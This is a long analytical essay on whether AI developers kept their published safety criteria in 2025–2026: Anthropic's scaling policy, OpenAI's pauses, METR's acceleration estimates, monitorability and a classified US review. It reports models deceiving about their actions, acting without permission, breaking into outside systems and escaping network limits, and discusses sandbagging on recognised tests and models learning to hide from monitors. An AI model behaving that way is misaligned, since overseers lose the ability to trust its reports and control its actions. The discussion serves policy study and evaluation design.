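Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported the same day that the company's policy, updated on 14 May, did not publicly define ASL-4. A spokesperson called the 2023 policy "outdated". Under an October 2024 revision, the levels referred to increasingly strict sets of safeguards, and Anthropic no longer had to define each one in advance. The company later added that the policy did contain capability thresholds for ASL-4. Obsolete accepted this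 but pointed out that the detailed warning tests were still missing. Anthropic also said it had ruled out the need for ASL-4 safeguards for Claude Opus 4. Outsiders could have checked that conclusion better if the company had published the warning tests beforehand.

Anthropic denied that it could change its policy whenever it liked, and pointed to its procedure for approving changes. But it did not mention in its main list of versions that it had dropped the promise. Readers could learn this only from a marked-up copy linked on the same page. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which the board must consult about changes, may also have been a weaker check than planned. It was due to appoint three of Anthropic's five directors by November 2024, but the company's website listed only four directors in May 2025.

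Neither side estimated what keeping the promise would have cost. Designing the warning tests would have taken specialists' time, which costs little compared with the value of a leading model. But if the tests were not ready by May 2025, Anthropic would have had to hold back Claude Opus 4 until they were. It avoided that risk without breaking its own rules by amending the promise seven months earlier. A manager has no more reason to fund the tests if the company will amend the promise than if it will break it. The promise's credibility therefore depends partly on how likely it is to still be in force when it matters.

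Developers can also fall short on a promise that is easy to keep. In 2023 Google and other companies told the White House that they would publish reports on their significant new models, including their safety evaluations. According to Obsolete, Google DeepMind went weeks in spring 2025 without publishing a safety report on its flagship model, and the first report, in April, contained little detail. Staff had already run the tests, so writing them up would have taken very little work. But the promise set no deadline, so Google could publish late without clearly breaking it.

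Anthropic's largest retreat came in February 2026, when it dropped the promise to pause.

### A week's delay for Claude 3.7 Sonnet

Anthropic's policy delayed a launch in February 2025. Shortly before Claude 3.7 Sonnet was due to go on sale, members of the safety team warned Dario Amodei that it might help people make biological weapons. Rivals were rushing to release their own models, and Amodei was closing an investment round that valued the company at more than $61 billion. He told the team to take the time it needed for rigorous tests, according to Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), which relays reporting by Bloomberg. If the model had reached ASL-3 and the required safeguards were not ready, the policy would have obliged Anthropic to weaken the model or postpone the launch.

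After almost a week of testing, the team concluded that the model was less capable than it had feared, and Anthropic released it. Amodei called the decision to delay "painful". This is a clear example of a company delaying a release to evaluate a model, and the policy gave the safety team a recognised reason to ask for the delay. But the model passed, so Anthropic never had to decide whether to delay longer.

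### OpenAI's pauses in August and September 2026

According to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all disclosed during 2026 that models under test had broken into other organisations' systems. One incident was the July attack on Hugging Face. On 7 August, OpenAI judged that Astra might have reached the company's Critical threshold for cyber attack, which requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

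On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had "temporarily slowed the pace of scaling" (PYMNTS, *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*). Its largest planned run was still on hold, in addition to the two-week pause in some reinforcement learning. OpenAI cited the attack and the finding about Astra as reasons. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that the company also shifted resources towards safety.

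The scope of the restrictions partly separates the two causes. Help Net Security reports that after the attack, OpenAI stopped frontier models in its research clusters from doing any work in which they could run code or use tools with access to the internet. That restriction did not depend on whether a model had reached a threshold, so the incident probably explains it. OpenAI applied its strictest controls to Astra and other cyber work because Astra might be Critical. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Frontier AI Training Over Safety Concerns After Hugging Face Breach* reports that some of Astra's training and evaluation stayed paused as a result. The criterion therefore seems to have caused at least this part of the restrictions. OpenAI also acted on preliminary evidence, without waiting to be certain that the threshold applied.

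This is the best evidence from 2026 that a developer kept a criterion at considerable expense. The attack probably made the criterion easier to keep, since a company that has just lost control of a model has other reasons to stop work on a more dangerous one. The longest restriction was also fairly short. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* dates the restart of the largest run to 28 August, three weeks after the finding.

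Sam Altman justified the pause more broadly. According to EdexLive's *OpenAI pauses some frontier AI training as model capabilities accelerate*, he said it followed from OpenAI's commitment to intervene when its models' capabilities begin to outpace its ability to make them safe. As worded, that commitment contains no threshold, so OpenAI could cite it to justify almost any pause, and outsiders could hardly prove that the company had violated it by continuing to train.

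The 11-day pause in September came after a model escaped its network restrictions, and no capability threshold appears to have required it. The pause stopped evaluation as well as training, so it cannot have increased testing while it lasted.

### Models that stayed unreleased

Later in September OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that the model had done worse than its predecessor on alignment tests. It was more often deceptive about which actions it had taken, went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools when that might be unsafe. Mowshowitz, who quotes the interview, welcomed the decision and OpenAI's openness about it.

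Evaluation clearly affected this decision, but OpenAI does not seem to have published a score the model had to reach. Altman described the cancellation as part of the "normal course" of business, on the grounds that the model would not have been good for users. A company has a commercial reason to withhold an assistant that exceeds its instructions and misreports what it did. The cost was probably modest too. GPT-6 Astra had been out for less than a month, and OpenAI hoped to train later models from the same base, so the company gave up one update and kept much of the investment.

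Anthropic held back the general release of its Mythos model from February to June 2026, according to Tech Trenches, a software developer's blog that is highly critical of the company. The blog quotes a post in which Amodei wrote that Anthropic had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". If so, no AI developer gave up more through restraint that year. Neither Anthropic's 2025 policy nor the one that replaced it in February clearly required the delay.

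Early access for selected partners reduced the cost of waiting. Outsiders cannot rule out other reasons for the delay, such as a shortage of chips to serve the model to everyone. Even so, the company accepted a delay many times longer than the one for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, despite having just dropped its promise to pause.

The company has since held back other models. In his November essay, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had recently paused the general release of new frontier models because its classifiers against misuse were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". According to the passage quoted in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026), it had also limited its own staff's use of one model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring. The release pause worked much like a criterion, because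 Anthropic delayed the release when a safeguard fell short. But a rival or critic could not have predicted the pause without knowing what the standard was.

### Anthropic's postponed training run

Anthropic also moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage, in which a model acquires its basic abilities. In *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, Lotz (2026) reports that the company mainly wanted time to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment. Amodei said Anthropic would delay further if progress was unsatisfactory by January.

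In the meantime, Anthropic found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Dozens of engineers moved from improving the models' capabilities to working on alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, as UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports, and Anthropic began training sensitive models on isolated clusters. Most of this effort went into protection and some into evaluation. Smaller research projects continued, and Amodei expects them to recover only part of the lost time.

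In the same essay, Amodei announced that after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it for research that makes later models more capable. Work on alignment, security and safety is exempt. Unlike the other delays, this one has a stated trigger and a fixed length, so it comes closest to a published criterion.

The wait sets research back by much less than two weeks, because research continues with the older model. If the new model would make capability research 20 percent faster, researchers would do 14 days' work during the wait instead of 16.8, and could make up the difference in a little over two days with the new model. If the new model doubled their speed, they would need a week to catch up. The lost progress therefore grows as models get better at AI research, which is also when Anthropic would have the strongest reason to relax the rule.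 Amodei calls the wait an experiment and says that it may become longer.

### What restraint costs

OpenAI's claim that its September pause hurt it competitively is plausible given developments at the time. Mowshowitz thought that Anthropic had a clear edge among the most capable models at the end of September because of Claude Opus 5.5. Anthropic must have trained that model before OpenAI stopped, so the pause did not create the edge, but it would have delayed OpenAI's response.

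Amodei similarly claims that Anthropic has often given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. He calls the six-week delay very substantial in so close a race. It would use up half of a three-month lead. Anthropic also warned investors in its prospectus, quoted by Tech Trenches, that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors". Like OpenAI, Amodei wants rules that would bind his rivals too, so he has a reason to stress how much a company loses by acting alone.

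Sceptics reply that neither company gave up what it valued most. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) pointed out in September that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's sale of shares. Tech Trenches notes that Anthropic also kept launching products, including Claude Opus 5.5 in September and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November. A postponed training run affects sales only from when its model would have been ready, so Anthropic had not yet borne most of the cost. These objections show that the cost was limited, but sales lost later still count towards it.

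Anthropic's share price is a poor guide to what investors thought of the delay. The shares rose by $14.57, or 15.9 percent, to close at $106.45 on 30 November, the day the delay made headlines, according to an Associated Press report carried by WSOC-TV. But MSCI, which compiles stock indexes, was adding Anthropic to its global indexes at the close of trading that day, so funds that track those indexes had to buy the shares whatever they thought of the delay. The Straits Times reported a price of $98.85 in early trading, so about half of the day's rise came later. That timing suggests that index buying contributed to the rise, although other traders may have bought early because they expected it.

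Tech Trenches concedes that it cannot say how much of the rise was due to the essay, but still concludes that the market did not see a six-week delay as a cost. That doesn't follow, because the shares would have closed at the same price if news of the delay had lowered it by $3 while index buying raised it by more than $17.

The delay was also partly known already, because Anthropic had disclosed in its prospectus of 26 October that it would postpone pretraining "for more than a month". On 30 November investors learned the new start date, the 14-day wait and Amodei's proposals for legislation. They may have liked the prospect of rules that Anthropic could afford better than its smaller competitors. The shares had already been unstable, and had fallen below their initial price of $83 the week before.

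### Whether outsiders can check a pause

A postponed training run is much harder for outsiders to confirm than a postponed release, because anyone can see that a model is not on sale. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see when pretraining begins, and that the company decides for itself when its security and alignment work is good enough. A company could therefore describe a delay caused by late chips as a safety measure.

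The prospectus gives outsiders some confidence that Anthropic had decided on a delay of more than a month, partly to protect its weights from theft. A company that makes a false statement to investors can face lawsuits and penalties, and for that reason even Tech Trenches believes that Anthropic did move something. Anthropic also filed the document before November, so it cannot have invented the postponement after missing the date. But the legal risk applies only to statements in the prospectus, which doesn't commit the company to any security standard that it must meet before training begins.

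Independent evaluators could check more. In October Anthropic began giving a team from METR employee-like access, and METR will publish the results of its risk assessments. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work, including some details of computing power and training, and wants outsiders to examine the evidence and report their conclusions. *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) quotes Amodei admitting in September that Anthropic was "still the ones choosing what to include and omit" in its own reports. An evaluator with access to planning documents could confirm both the original date and the new one, but none appears to have done so publicly.

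Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks that evaluators at both Anthropic and OpenAI have less than full employee-like access, partly because the companies want to protect their intellectual property. Karpf objects to Amodei's comparison with bank supervision, arguing that bank supervisors are effective only because the government can impose serious penalties. An evaluator who found that Anthropic had started training early could say so if the company's confidentiality terms allowed it, but could not make the company stop. The embarrassment might still be expensive for a company that has just sold shares to the public.

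The computing records that Dean and Larsen propose would help with part of the problem. A big pretraining run uses so many chips for so long that it would be hard to hide from an auditor who could see every job. The records would show when training began but not when the company had originally planned to begin, so an evaluator would also need a copy of the schedule from before the delay.

A published criterion makes restraint easier to verify, because outsiders do not have to know what the company would otherwise have done. If a developer has promised not to release a model until a named evaluator passes it, outsiders need only know whether the evaluator has passed it and whether the model is on sale. The 14-day wait has some of this advantage, but Anthropic decides which models advance the frontier and which research counts as safety work. Tech Trenches adds that Amodei names nobody to check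 the 14 days and does not promise a public log of which jobs used the new model.

### When developers kept their promises

| Case | Published criterion | Cost of restraint or compliance | What decided the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | Stronger safeguards before release if the model had reached ASL-3 | Almost a week | The criterion, with Amodei's support |
| Google DeepMind's report, spring 2025 | A report on each significant new model, with no deadline | Staff time | Discretion; the report was late |
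| ASL-4 definition, May 2025 | Thresholds and warning tests before ASL-3 | Staff time, and possibly a delay to Claude Opus 4 | Discretion, through a formal revision |
| ASL-3 safeguards, May 2025 | Safeguards unless Anthropic could show that the risk was low | "Reasonable", according to Anthropic | The criterion |
| Anthropic's promise to pause, February 2026 | No scaling or release without adequate safeguards | Possibly a pause of several years | Discretion, through a formal revision |
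| Mythos, February to June 2026 | None that clearly applied | Part of a lead of several months | Discretion |
| OpenAI's August pause | Safeguards during development at the Critical threshold | Two weeks of some training, and longer for Astra | An incident and the criterion |
| OpenAI's September pause | None that clearly applied | 11 days | An incident |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | No published pass mark | One release | Discretion, after tests |
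| Anthropic's postponed training run | None that clearly applied | At least six weeks | Discretion |

The 14-day wait is too new to count. In six of the ten cases, a developer had published a promise that applied. Developers kept three of these promises, counting OpenAI's in August, and revised or were slow to honour the others. If these six were a random sample, the 95 percent confidence interval for the share of promises kept would run from about 12 to 88 percent. The sample is not random, because four of the six promises come from Anthropic and a company may quietly ignore a promise that nobody is watching.

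In all three cases where a company kept its promise, it knew roughly what it had to do, expected to finish within weeks or months, and could still sell the model afterwards. Anthropic abandoned its promise to pause when it no longer knew how to meet the requirements and feared a delay of years. Google's late report shows that a company can break a promise even when it is easy to keep. A definite trigger with an immediate consequence probably also helped companies keep the three promises.

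The longest delays of 2026 were discretionary, so a staff member planning a six-month trial could not have relied on them in advance. The delays therefore gave developers little reason to start expensive evaluations early. People who expect little from firm promises can still cite these delays as evidence that a company will restrain itself without one.

No developer in these cases held back a finished, commercially valuable model for months because its published criterion required it to. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed its tests, Anthropic was able to build its ASL-3 safeguards, and OpenAI released Astra in September. Nobody has yet seen whether a developer will keep to its published criterion when its best model fails and there is no quick remedy.

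## Whether criteria can be fixed and measured in advance

A developer can keep to a criterion only if someone can tell whether a model meets it. Writing the criterion years ahead gives staff time to build tests and safeguards, but they have to guess which abilities will be dangerous and which tests will still be difficult for models. Waiting until the model is nearly finished lets them describe the danger much better, but leaves no time to prepare.

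Anthropic ran into problems with its early guesses within a year. Its 2023 policy aimed for a sixfold margin in effective compute between a warning and the danger. In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had not designed its tests in one area to establish that margin, because it could not confidently predict such margins with its techniques. Staff had relied on observation and rough predictions instead. They had also replaced the policy's placeholder tasks for testing autonomy. Anthropic thought the new tasks were better, and they may well have been, but anyone who had spent the year preparing for the old ones would have wasted some of that work.

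Tests also become less informative as models improve. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* describes how models learn to ace a benchmark almost as soon as it appears, a problem known as saturation. Researchers then build a harder benchmark, but they cannot compare its scores with the old ones. On the forum LessWrong, wunan quotes a commentator who noted that, by Anthropic's account, all the company's tests of AI research ability were close to saturation. A low score on such a test is good evidence that a model is below the threshold, if the testers tried hard enough, but a nearly perfect score doesn't establish that the model is above it.

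### A threshold for the pace of progress

Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research depends less on any single test, because a company can reach it through fast progress as well as through one model's skill. In version 3.0 of the policy, Anthropic described AI that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling either the rate at which AI capabilities improve or the productivity of researchers. Anthropic clarified in version 3.1, in April 2026, that it meant the rate of improvement in capabilities.

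By the summer, Anthropic may have passed its threshold under one reading but not the other. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, used Anthropic's report that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Every economic model he tried implied that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' output, assuming the code was as good and as concise as before. Some of his colleagues disagree with his assumptions and conclusion. But if he is right, Anthropic had already passed the productivity version of the threshold when it said publicly in August that AI had not yet doubled the pace of progress.

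Researchers' productivity can rise much faster than progress because they have to wait for experiments. Suppose a project takes 100 days, half spent writing code and half running experiments. If coding becomes eight times as fast, the project still takes about 56 days, so it is only 1.8 times as fast. Staff at Anthropic estimated in informal polls in October that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. METR considered this very weak evidence about the company as a whole, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

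The baseline has changed too. Version 3.0 used the years 2018–2024, which people could study. The current policy, as Zinner describes it, compares the pace of progress with what Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI, and also with the fastest extended progress it has observed without such help. The first comparison requires an estimate, because nobody can observe how fast Anthropic would be moving in 2026 without AI.

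### How Anthropic came to declare the threshold met

The August Risk Report put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite. The private version's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

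METR read both versions and calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Most of the researchers involved, at METR and Anthropic, leaned towards thinking they had not.

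Anthropic then changed its position in successive versions of its prospectus, which Zinner quotes. On 26 October it warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November it admitted that this had already happened, and said that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it announced that it had met the threshold. For this conclusion it relied on its overall pace and its expectations for later models, not on observations of its current ones.

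The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, which describes the model's abilities and risks, is dated a day earlier. In it, Anthropic judged that the model did not meet the threshold and did not seem close to replacing the company's researchers.

Pace has to be measured across a series of models, so one model's results cannot establish it. Suppose models would gain 10 points a year on some index without AI's help. A company's models gained 18 points in the past year, or 1.8 times that baseline, and it expects the next ones to gain 24 in the coming year, or 2.4 times. It could truthfully report that its newest model has not brought about a doubling of the pace and that it expects one. The threshold in Anthropic's policy applies when the company will "observe or expect" the doubling, so it covers both observed and expected doublings.

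Including expectations gives the company time to act, since benchmark results are available only after the research that produced them. But it makes the threshold harder to check. Anthropic did not tell investors which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected, or when. A less candid company could have forecast 1.9 instead of 2.1, and no outsider could have shown that the forecast was wrong.

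Staff also could not be sure what would happen if the threshold were met. In early November, UA.News reported in *Anthropic may near AI self-improvement threshold* that Anthropic was considering updating the policy again to preserve human control over the development of frontier models.

### METR's measurement of Anthropic's pace

The most thorough outside attempt to measure this pace is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR assigned the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff to it for 11 weeks and held about 15 interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks, to compare how quickly the company's models improved before and after October 2025.

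Their data included models that the public had never used. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three, Models 2, 3 and 4, which finished training between July and October. METR could find out when most employees had got access to each model, which put released and unreleased models on the same timeline.

The estimate depends heavily on which models and assumptions go into it:

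| Analysis | Pace since October 2025, compared with before |
|---|---|
| METR's main analysis | 1.9 times |
| Anthropic's earlier figure, without the newest unreleased models | 1.7 times |
| METR's analysis with models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| Other assumptions about how difficult the benchmark tasks are | 1.1 to 2.9 times |

The main estimate has a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, but this covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. METR thought most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well. It suggested that the lower figure of 1.4 may have arisen because the index underrated Anthropic's earlier models, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other developers do.

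METR judged from all its evidence that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration.

These figures do not settle whether Anthropic had crossed its threshold. If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80 percent of the increase, the pace without AI would be about 1.2 times the old one. Anthropic would then be moving about 1.7 times as fast as it would without AI, which is short of a doubling. If the pace has tripled, the same rough calculation gives 2.1, which is enough. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes a firmer conclusion from METR's Ajeya Cotra,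 who thought, on her reading of the report and the policy, that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

METR also warned that the benchmarks are increasingly saturated and that Anthropic's progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the acceleration. Readers cannot resolve these doubts because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Midway through the work, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. That check could have provided some of the missing evidence on whether criteria affect spending.

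### Why biological thresholds proved ambiguous

Anthropic's thresholds for biological weapons concern what people could do with a model's help. A written test measures whether the model can answer questions about the relevant biology correctly, but not whether a novice could follow its advice, notice a failed step and try again. So when models passed most of the quick tests, Anthropic still couldn't tell whether they had reached the thresholds, a situation it calls a "zone of ambiguity".

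Laboratory trials test more directly whether a model helps novices, but they are slow. If a trial takes nine months and the company releases a model every three, the result describes a model that is three releases old. A finding that the old model helped novices would still suggest that its successors do too, since they are probably at least as capable, but a finding that it did not help would reveal little about them. Trials can therefore hardly clear newer models for release unless the developer holds those models back until it has tested them too.

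Ambiguous results also did little to help Anthropic persuade governments and other companies to act, as it had hoped to do once a model crossed a threshold.

### Models that recognise a test

A pass is less informative if the model can tell that it is being tested. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10 percent chance that its model would misbehave in real use, and its test would catch such a model 90 percent of the time. A pass would lower the probability to about 1 percent. But if there is an 80 percent chance that a badly behaved model would recognise the test and behave well throughout, the test would catch it only 18 percent of the time. A pass would then lower the probability only to about 8 percent, although the test would cost the developer the same.

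Capability tests have a similar weakness because a model that recognises a test of dangerous skills might do badly on purpose. Testers can make their tasks look more like real work, or measure how often a model mentions that it suspects a test. OpenAI has recommended setting a level of recognition that would block further work. But a model may recognise a test without mentioning it, so a low measured level is only partly reassuring. A developer could also meet that criterion by training its model not to mention its suspicions, which would make the problem worse.

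### Perplexity as a shared measure

OpenAI's 30 November proposal would base common thresholds partly on perplexity, which OpenAI calls its "closest approximation of model IQ". Anews, a Turkish news site, reports that the proposal builds on a 22 November essay by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who asked developers to agree on shared measures of progress.

A language model reads a text one token at a time and gives a probability to each possible next token. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative logarithm of the probabilities that it gave to the tokens that actually came next:

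perplexity = exp( −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n )

For example, if a model gives three tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, the negative logarithms are 0.693, 1.386 and 2.079. Their average is 1.386, and the exponential of that is a perplexity of 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. A better model that gave the same tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.25 would have a perplexity of about 2.5.

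Perplexity suits a criterion written in advance because it usually falls fairly smoothly as developers train larger models on more data. A developer can therefore estimate before a training run roughly when the model will reach a given perplexity, and start preparing. Perplexity also takes little compute to calculate, and a model gets partial credit for every prediction, so it doesn't saturate as abruptly as a set of tasks that a model either passes or fails.

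Comparing models from different companies is harder because developers split text into tokens differently, which changes the perplexity. The first model above gave the whole text a probability of 1 in 64. If another company's model gave it the same probability but split it into two tokens instead of three, its perplexity would be 8 instead of 4, even though it predicted the text equally well. Developers can correct for this by averaging over characters instead of tokens. They would also have to agree on the text and keep it out of their training data, because a model trained on a passage predicts it unusually well.

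A more basic limit is that perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, not how much harm it can do. Reinforcement learning can make a model much better at hacking without lowering its perplexity, and a developer that wanted to avoid crossing a threshold could put more of its effort into that kind of training. Nobody knows what perplexity corresponds to the ability to help make a virus. OpenAI wants to use the measure alongside other evaluations, which suggests that it does not consider perplexity sufficient. Perplexity is probably more useful for deciding when to begin expensive tests than for replacing them.

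### Monitorability as the first condition

OpenAI wants the first threshold to depend on monitorability because its models have become harder to monitor as they have grown more capable. There is a good case for putting this condition first. If people cannot detect unsafe behaviour, tests of a model's conduct are hard to interpret, because a clean record may mean either that the model behaved well or that its monitors missed something. Monitoring also protects against harm during training and internal use, before customer safeguards matter.

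Researchers can measure monitorability by planting behaviour for a monitor to detect. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes an experiment in which some AI agents pursued a hidden task alongside an ordinary software task, while another model reviewed their actions and flagged suspicious ones. METR examined how the relative strength of the two models affected detection, and how much access to the agent's reasoning helped the monitor.

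A criterion based on such a test has to limit false alarms as well as missed detections. A company's agents might carry out 10,000 tasks a day, ten of which involve something hidden. A monitor that catches 90 percent of hidden tasks and wrongly flags 1 percent of innocent ones would find nine of the ten and raise about 100 false alarms. Staff could probably check them all. If the monitor wrongly flagged 20 percent, staff would face about 2,000 false alarms a day and might start ignoring them.

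The result also depends on the particular agent and monitor, so a pass may not carry over to the next model. If a developer penalises a model in training whenever the monitor catches it, the model may learn to hide its behaviour instead of stopping, and the number of alerts would fall either way.

### Training towards the test, and some remedies

Any fixed test gives a developer a reason to improve the score without reducing the danger. Suppose a model can do 60 percent of the tasks involved in some kind of attack, and the criterion uses 50 published tasks. The developer could train the model to fail or refuse those 50 and score zero, while leaving its ability on the rest much the same. A developer that is free to choose its test can skip this training and choose a test that is easy to pass. Scores can also become distorted by accident, because published tasks spread across the web and end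 up in training data.

Keeping test tasks secret helps prevent developers from training models on them. Marcus, in *The latest AI scaling graph*, notes that METR leaves most of its software tasks unpublished for this reason. He praises the care that went into the tasks but thinks METR draws the wrong conclusions from the results. A tester can compare a model's scores on published and secret tasks, and a much higher score on the published ones suggests that the developer trained towards them. With 50 secret tasks, the margin of error is about 14 percentage points either way, so only a fairly large gap would be detectable. The tasks also may not stay secret, because the developer usually runs the model on its own computers and could record them. Evaluators therefore have to keep writing new tasks, which adds to the cost of each test.

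Outside evaluators can notice when a developer has chosen a convenient measure or described a result too favourably. METR's figure of 1.97 gave readers a much better idea of Anthropic's position than "less than a factor of 2" did. But evaluators depend on developers for access, and METR acknowledged that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies. It also disclosed that one member of the team had declined a job offer from Anthropic. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work.

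A schedule of revisions would let developers replace saturated tests without changing the rules whenever the rules became inconvenient. Anthropic reworded its automated-research threshold in April 2026, less than six weeks after publishing it, and revised its threshold for new chemical and biological weapons in May. It is hard for a team to plan a long study around wording that may change so soon. If revisions came once a year and applied only to models not yet in training, staff would know how long a test would count. But if Anthropic now makes two years of progress in one, each year's test has to remain useful through twice as much change. The schedule would probably need an exception for tests that models saturate early, with someone other than the developer deciding when to use it.

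Forecasts could replace fixed tests as the trigger for pausing development. In *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts*, Abaluck (2026) proposes that a government or other outside body run several AI models with read-only access to every leading developer's code, training runs and research notes. Each model would estimate the probability of specified disasters over the next one, three, six and 12 months. If the probability rose above a set level, development would pause until the probability had fallen for a fixed period.

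Each forecast would have to be worded as exactly as a contract on a betting market. Abaluck's example is the probability that an AI-assisted biological incident kills at least a million people by 1 June 2029 if OpenAI releases a hypothetical GPT-7 before June 2028 without stronger biosecurity safeguards. The incident would count only if the model was a substantial cause. The definition of the harm could stay fixed as the evidence about it changed, so the trigger would not depend on a test that might saturate.

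The forecasts are not yet good enough. Abaluck finds that the best language models match the median member of the public but fall short of proven expert forecasters, and he wants human forecasters involved until models catch up. Disasters are also too rare to be a good test of a forecaster. If the true risk were 1 percent a year, the chance of a decade without a disaster would be 90 percent, and at 2 percent a year it would still be 82 percent. Abaluck would therefore judge the models on more frequent events, such as release dates, benchmark scores and small security incidents. Models that predict those events well may not predict catastrophes well.

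Developers could try to hide information from the forecasters, and the AI models under review could try to collude with the models assessing them. Abaluck suggests penalizing concealment heavily and using forecasting models from several sources without telling developers which ones. He doesn't specify what probability should trigger a pause, except to say that a risk of extinction above 10 percent within a year would require immediate action.

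A developer facing such a trigger would have a reason to pay for any evaluation likely to lower the forecast. But it could not know in advance how much evidence would be enough, so it might hesitate to start a long trial that could leave the forecast unchanged.

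## What government review shows about predictable criteria

In 2026 the US government set up a review whose standard is classified, so developers are unsure how much evidence will be enough. California and the EU instead hold developers mostly to criteria that the developers write themselves. In medicine, regulators set the standard and can tell a company what it is before the company pays for a trial.

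### A classified standard

President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on 2 June 2026. Under the order, the National Security Agency (NSA) and other agencies develop classified tests of models' cyber abilities. The NSA's director decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model", and agencies share their assessments with developers "as appropriate". A developer can ask whether a model it is still building qualifies. If it does, the developer can let the government examine it for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it. Participation is voluntary, and this part of the order does not authorise mandatory licensing.

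A developer can therefore plan for the length of the review but not for its standard. The law firm Skadden suggests in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026) that developers consider whether their release schedules should allow for the 30 days. Developers could use that time for their own tests, as they could with any planned delay, but the order gives them no reason to run a trial on biological weapons because it concerns only cyber abilities. A draft from May had given the government 90 days, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. The Congressional Research Service says in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that 30 days may be too short to identify some risks.

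Officials finished the review framework by their 1 August deadline. Constantin (2026) reports in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the White House would not disclose the framework's contents or who had seen it. Large AI companies had helped to draft it, but Gold's (2026) sources in *White House to meet with top AI companies* did not know how the government would define a frontier model, whether it would include models with downloadable weights, or which agency would lead the review. The Standard's *Trump admin to review 'closed' AI models before release* then relayed an Axios report that the review would cover only closed models, whose developers do not release the weights.

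Some companies now know more about the framework than others because the White House previewed it with a selected group and mostly left out smaller and open-source developers, according to Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*. In September, more than 25 organisations from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework. Sam Altman said that OpenAI had submitted Astra for review and called the process "productive". But CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* notes that neither the government nor the companies have to publish results or say who took part.

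The non-profit Protect Democracy sued for the records and received 132 pages. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, thought these pages revealed the framework only "very partly". The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration later declined to produce key documents, despite an agreement with the group.

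The government has good reason to keep its test questions secret, as Max Fenkell of Scale AI argues in FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. Scale AI built a chemistry test with the government's AI testing centre. The government could keep the questions secret and still publish which abilities they cover and what counts as a pass.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

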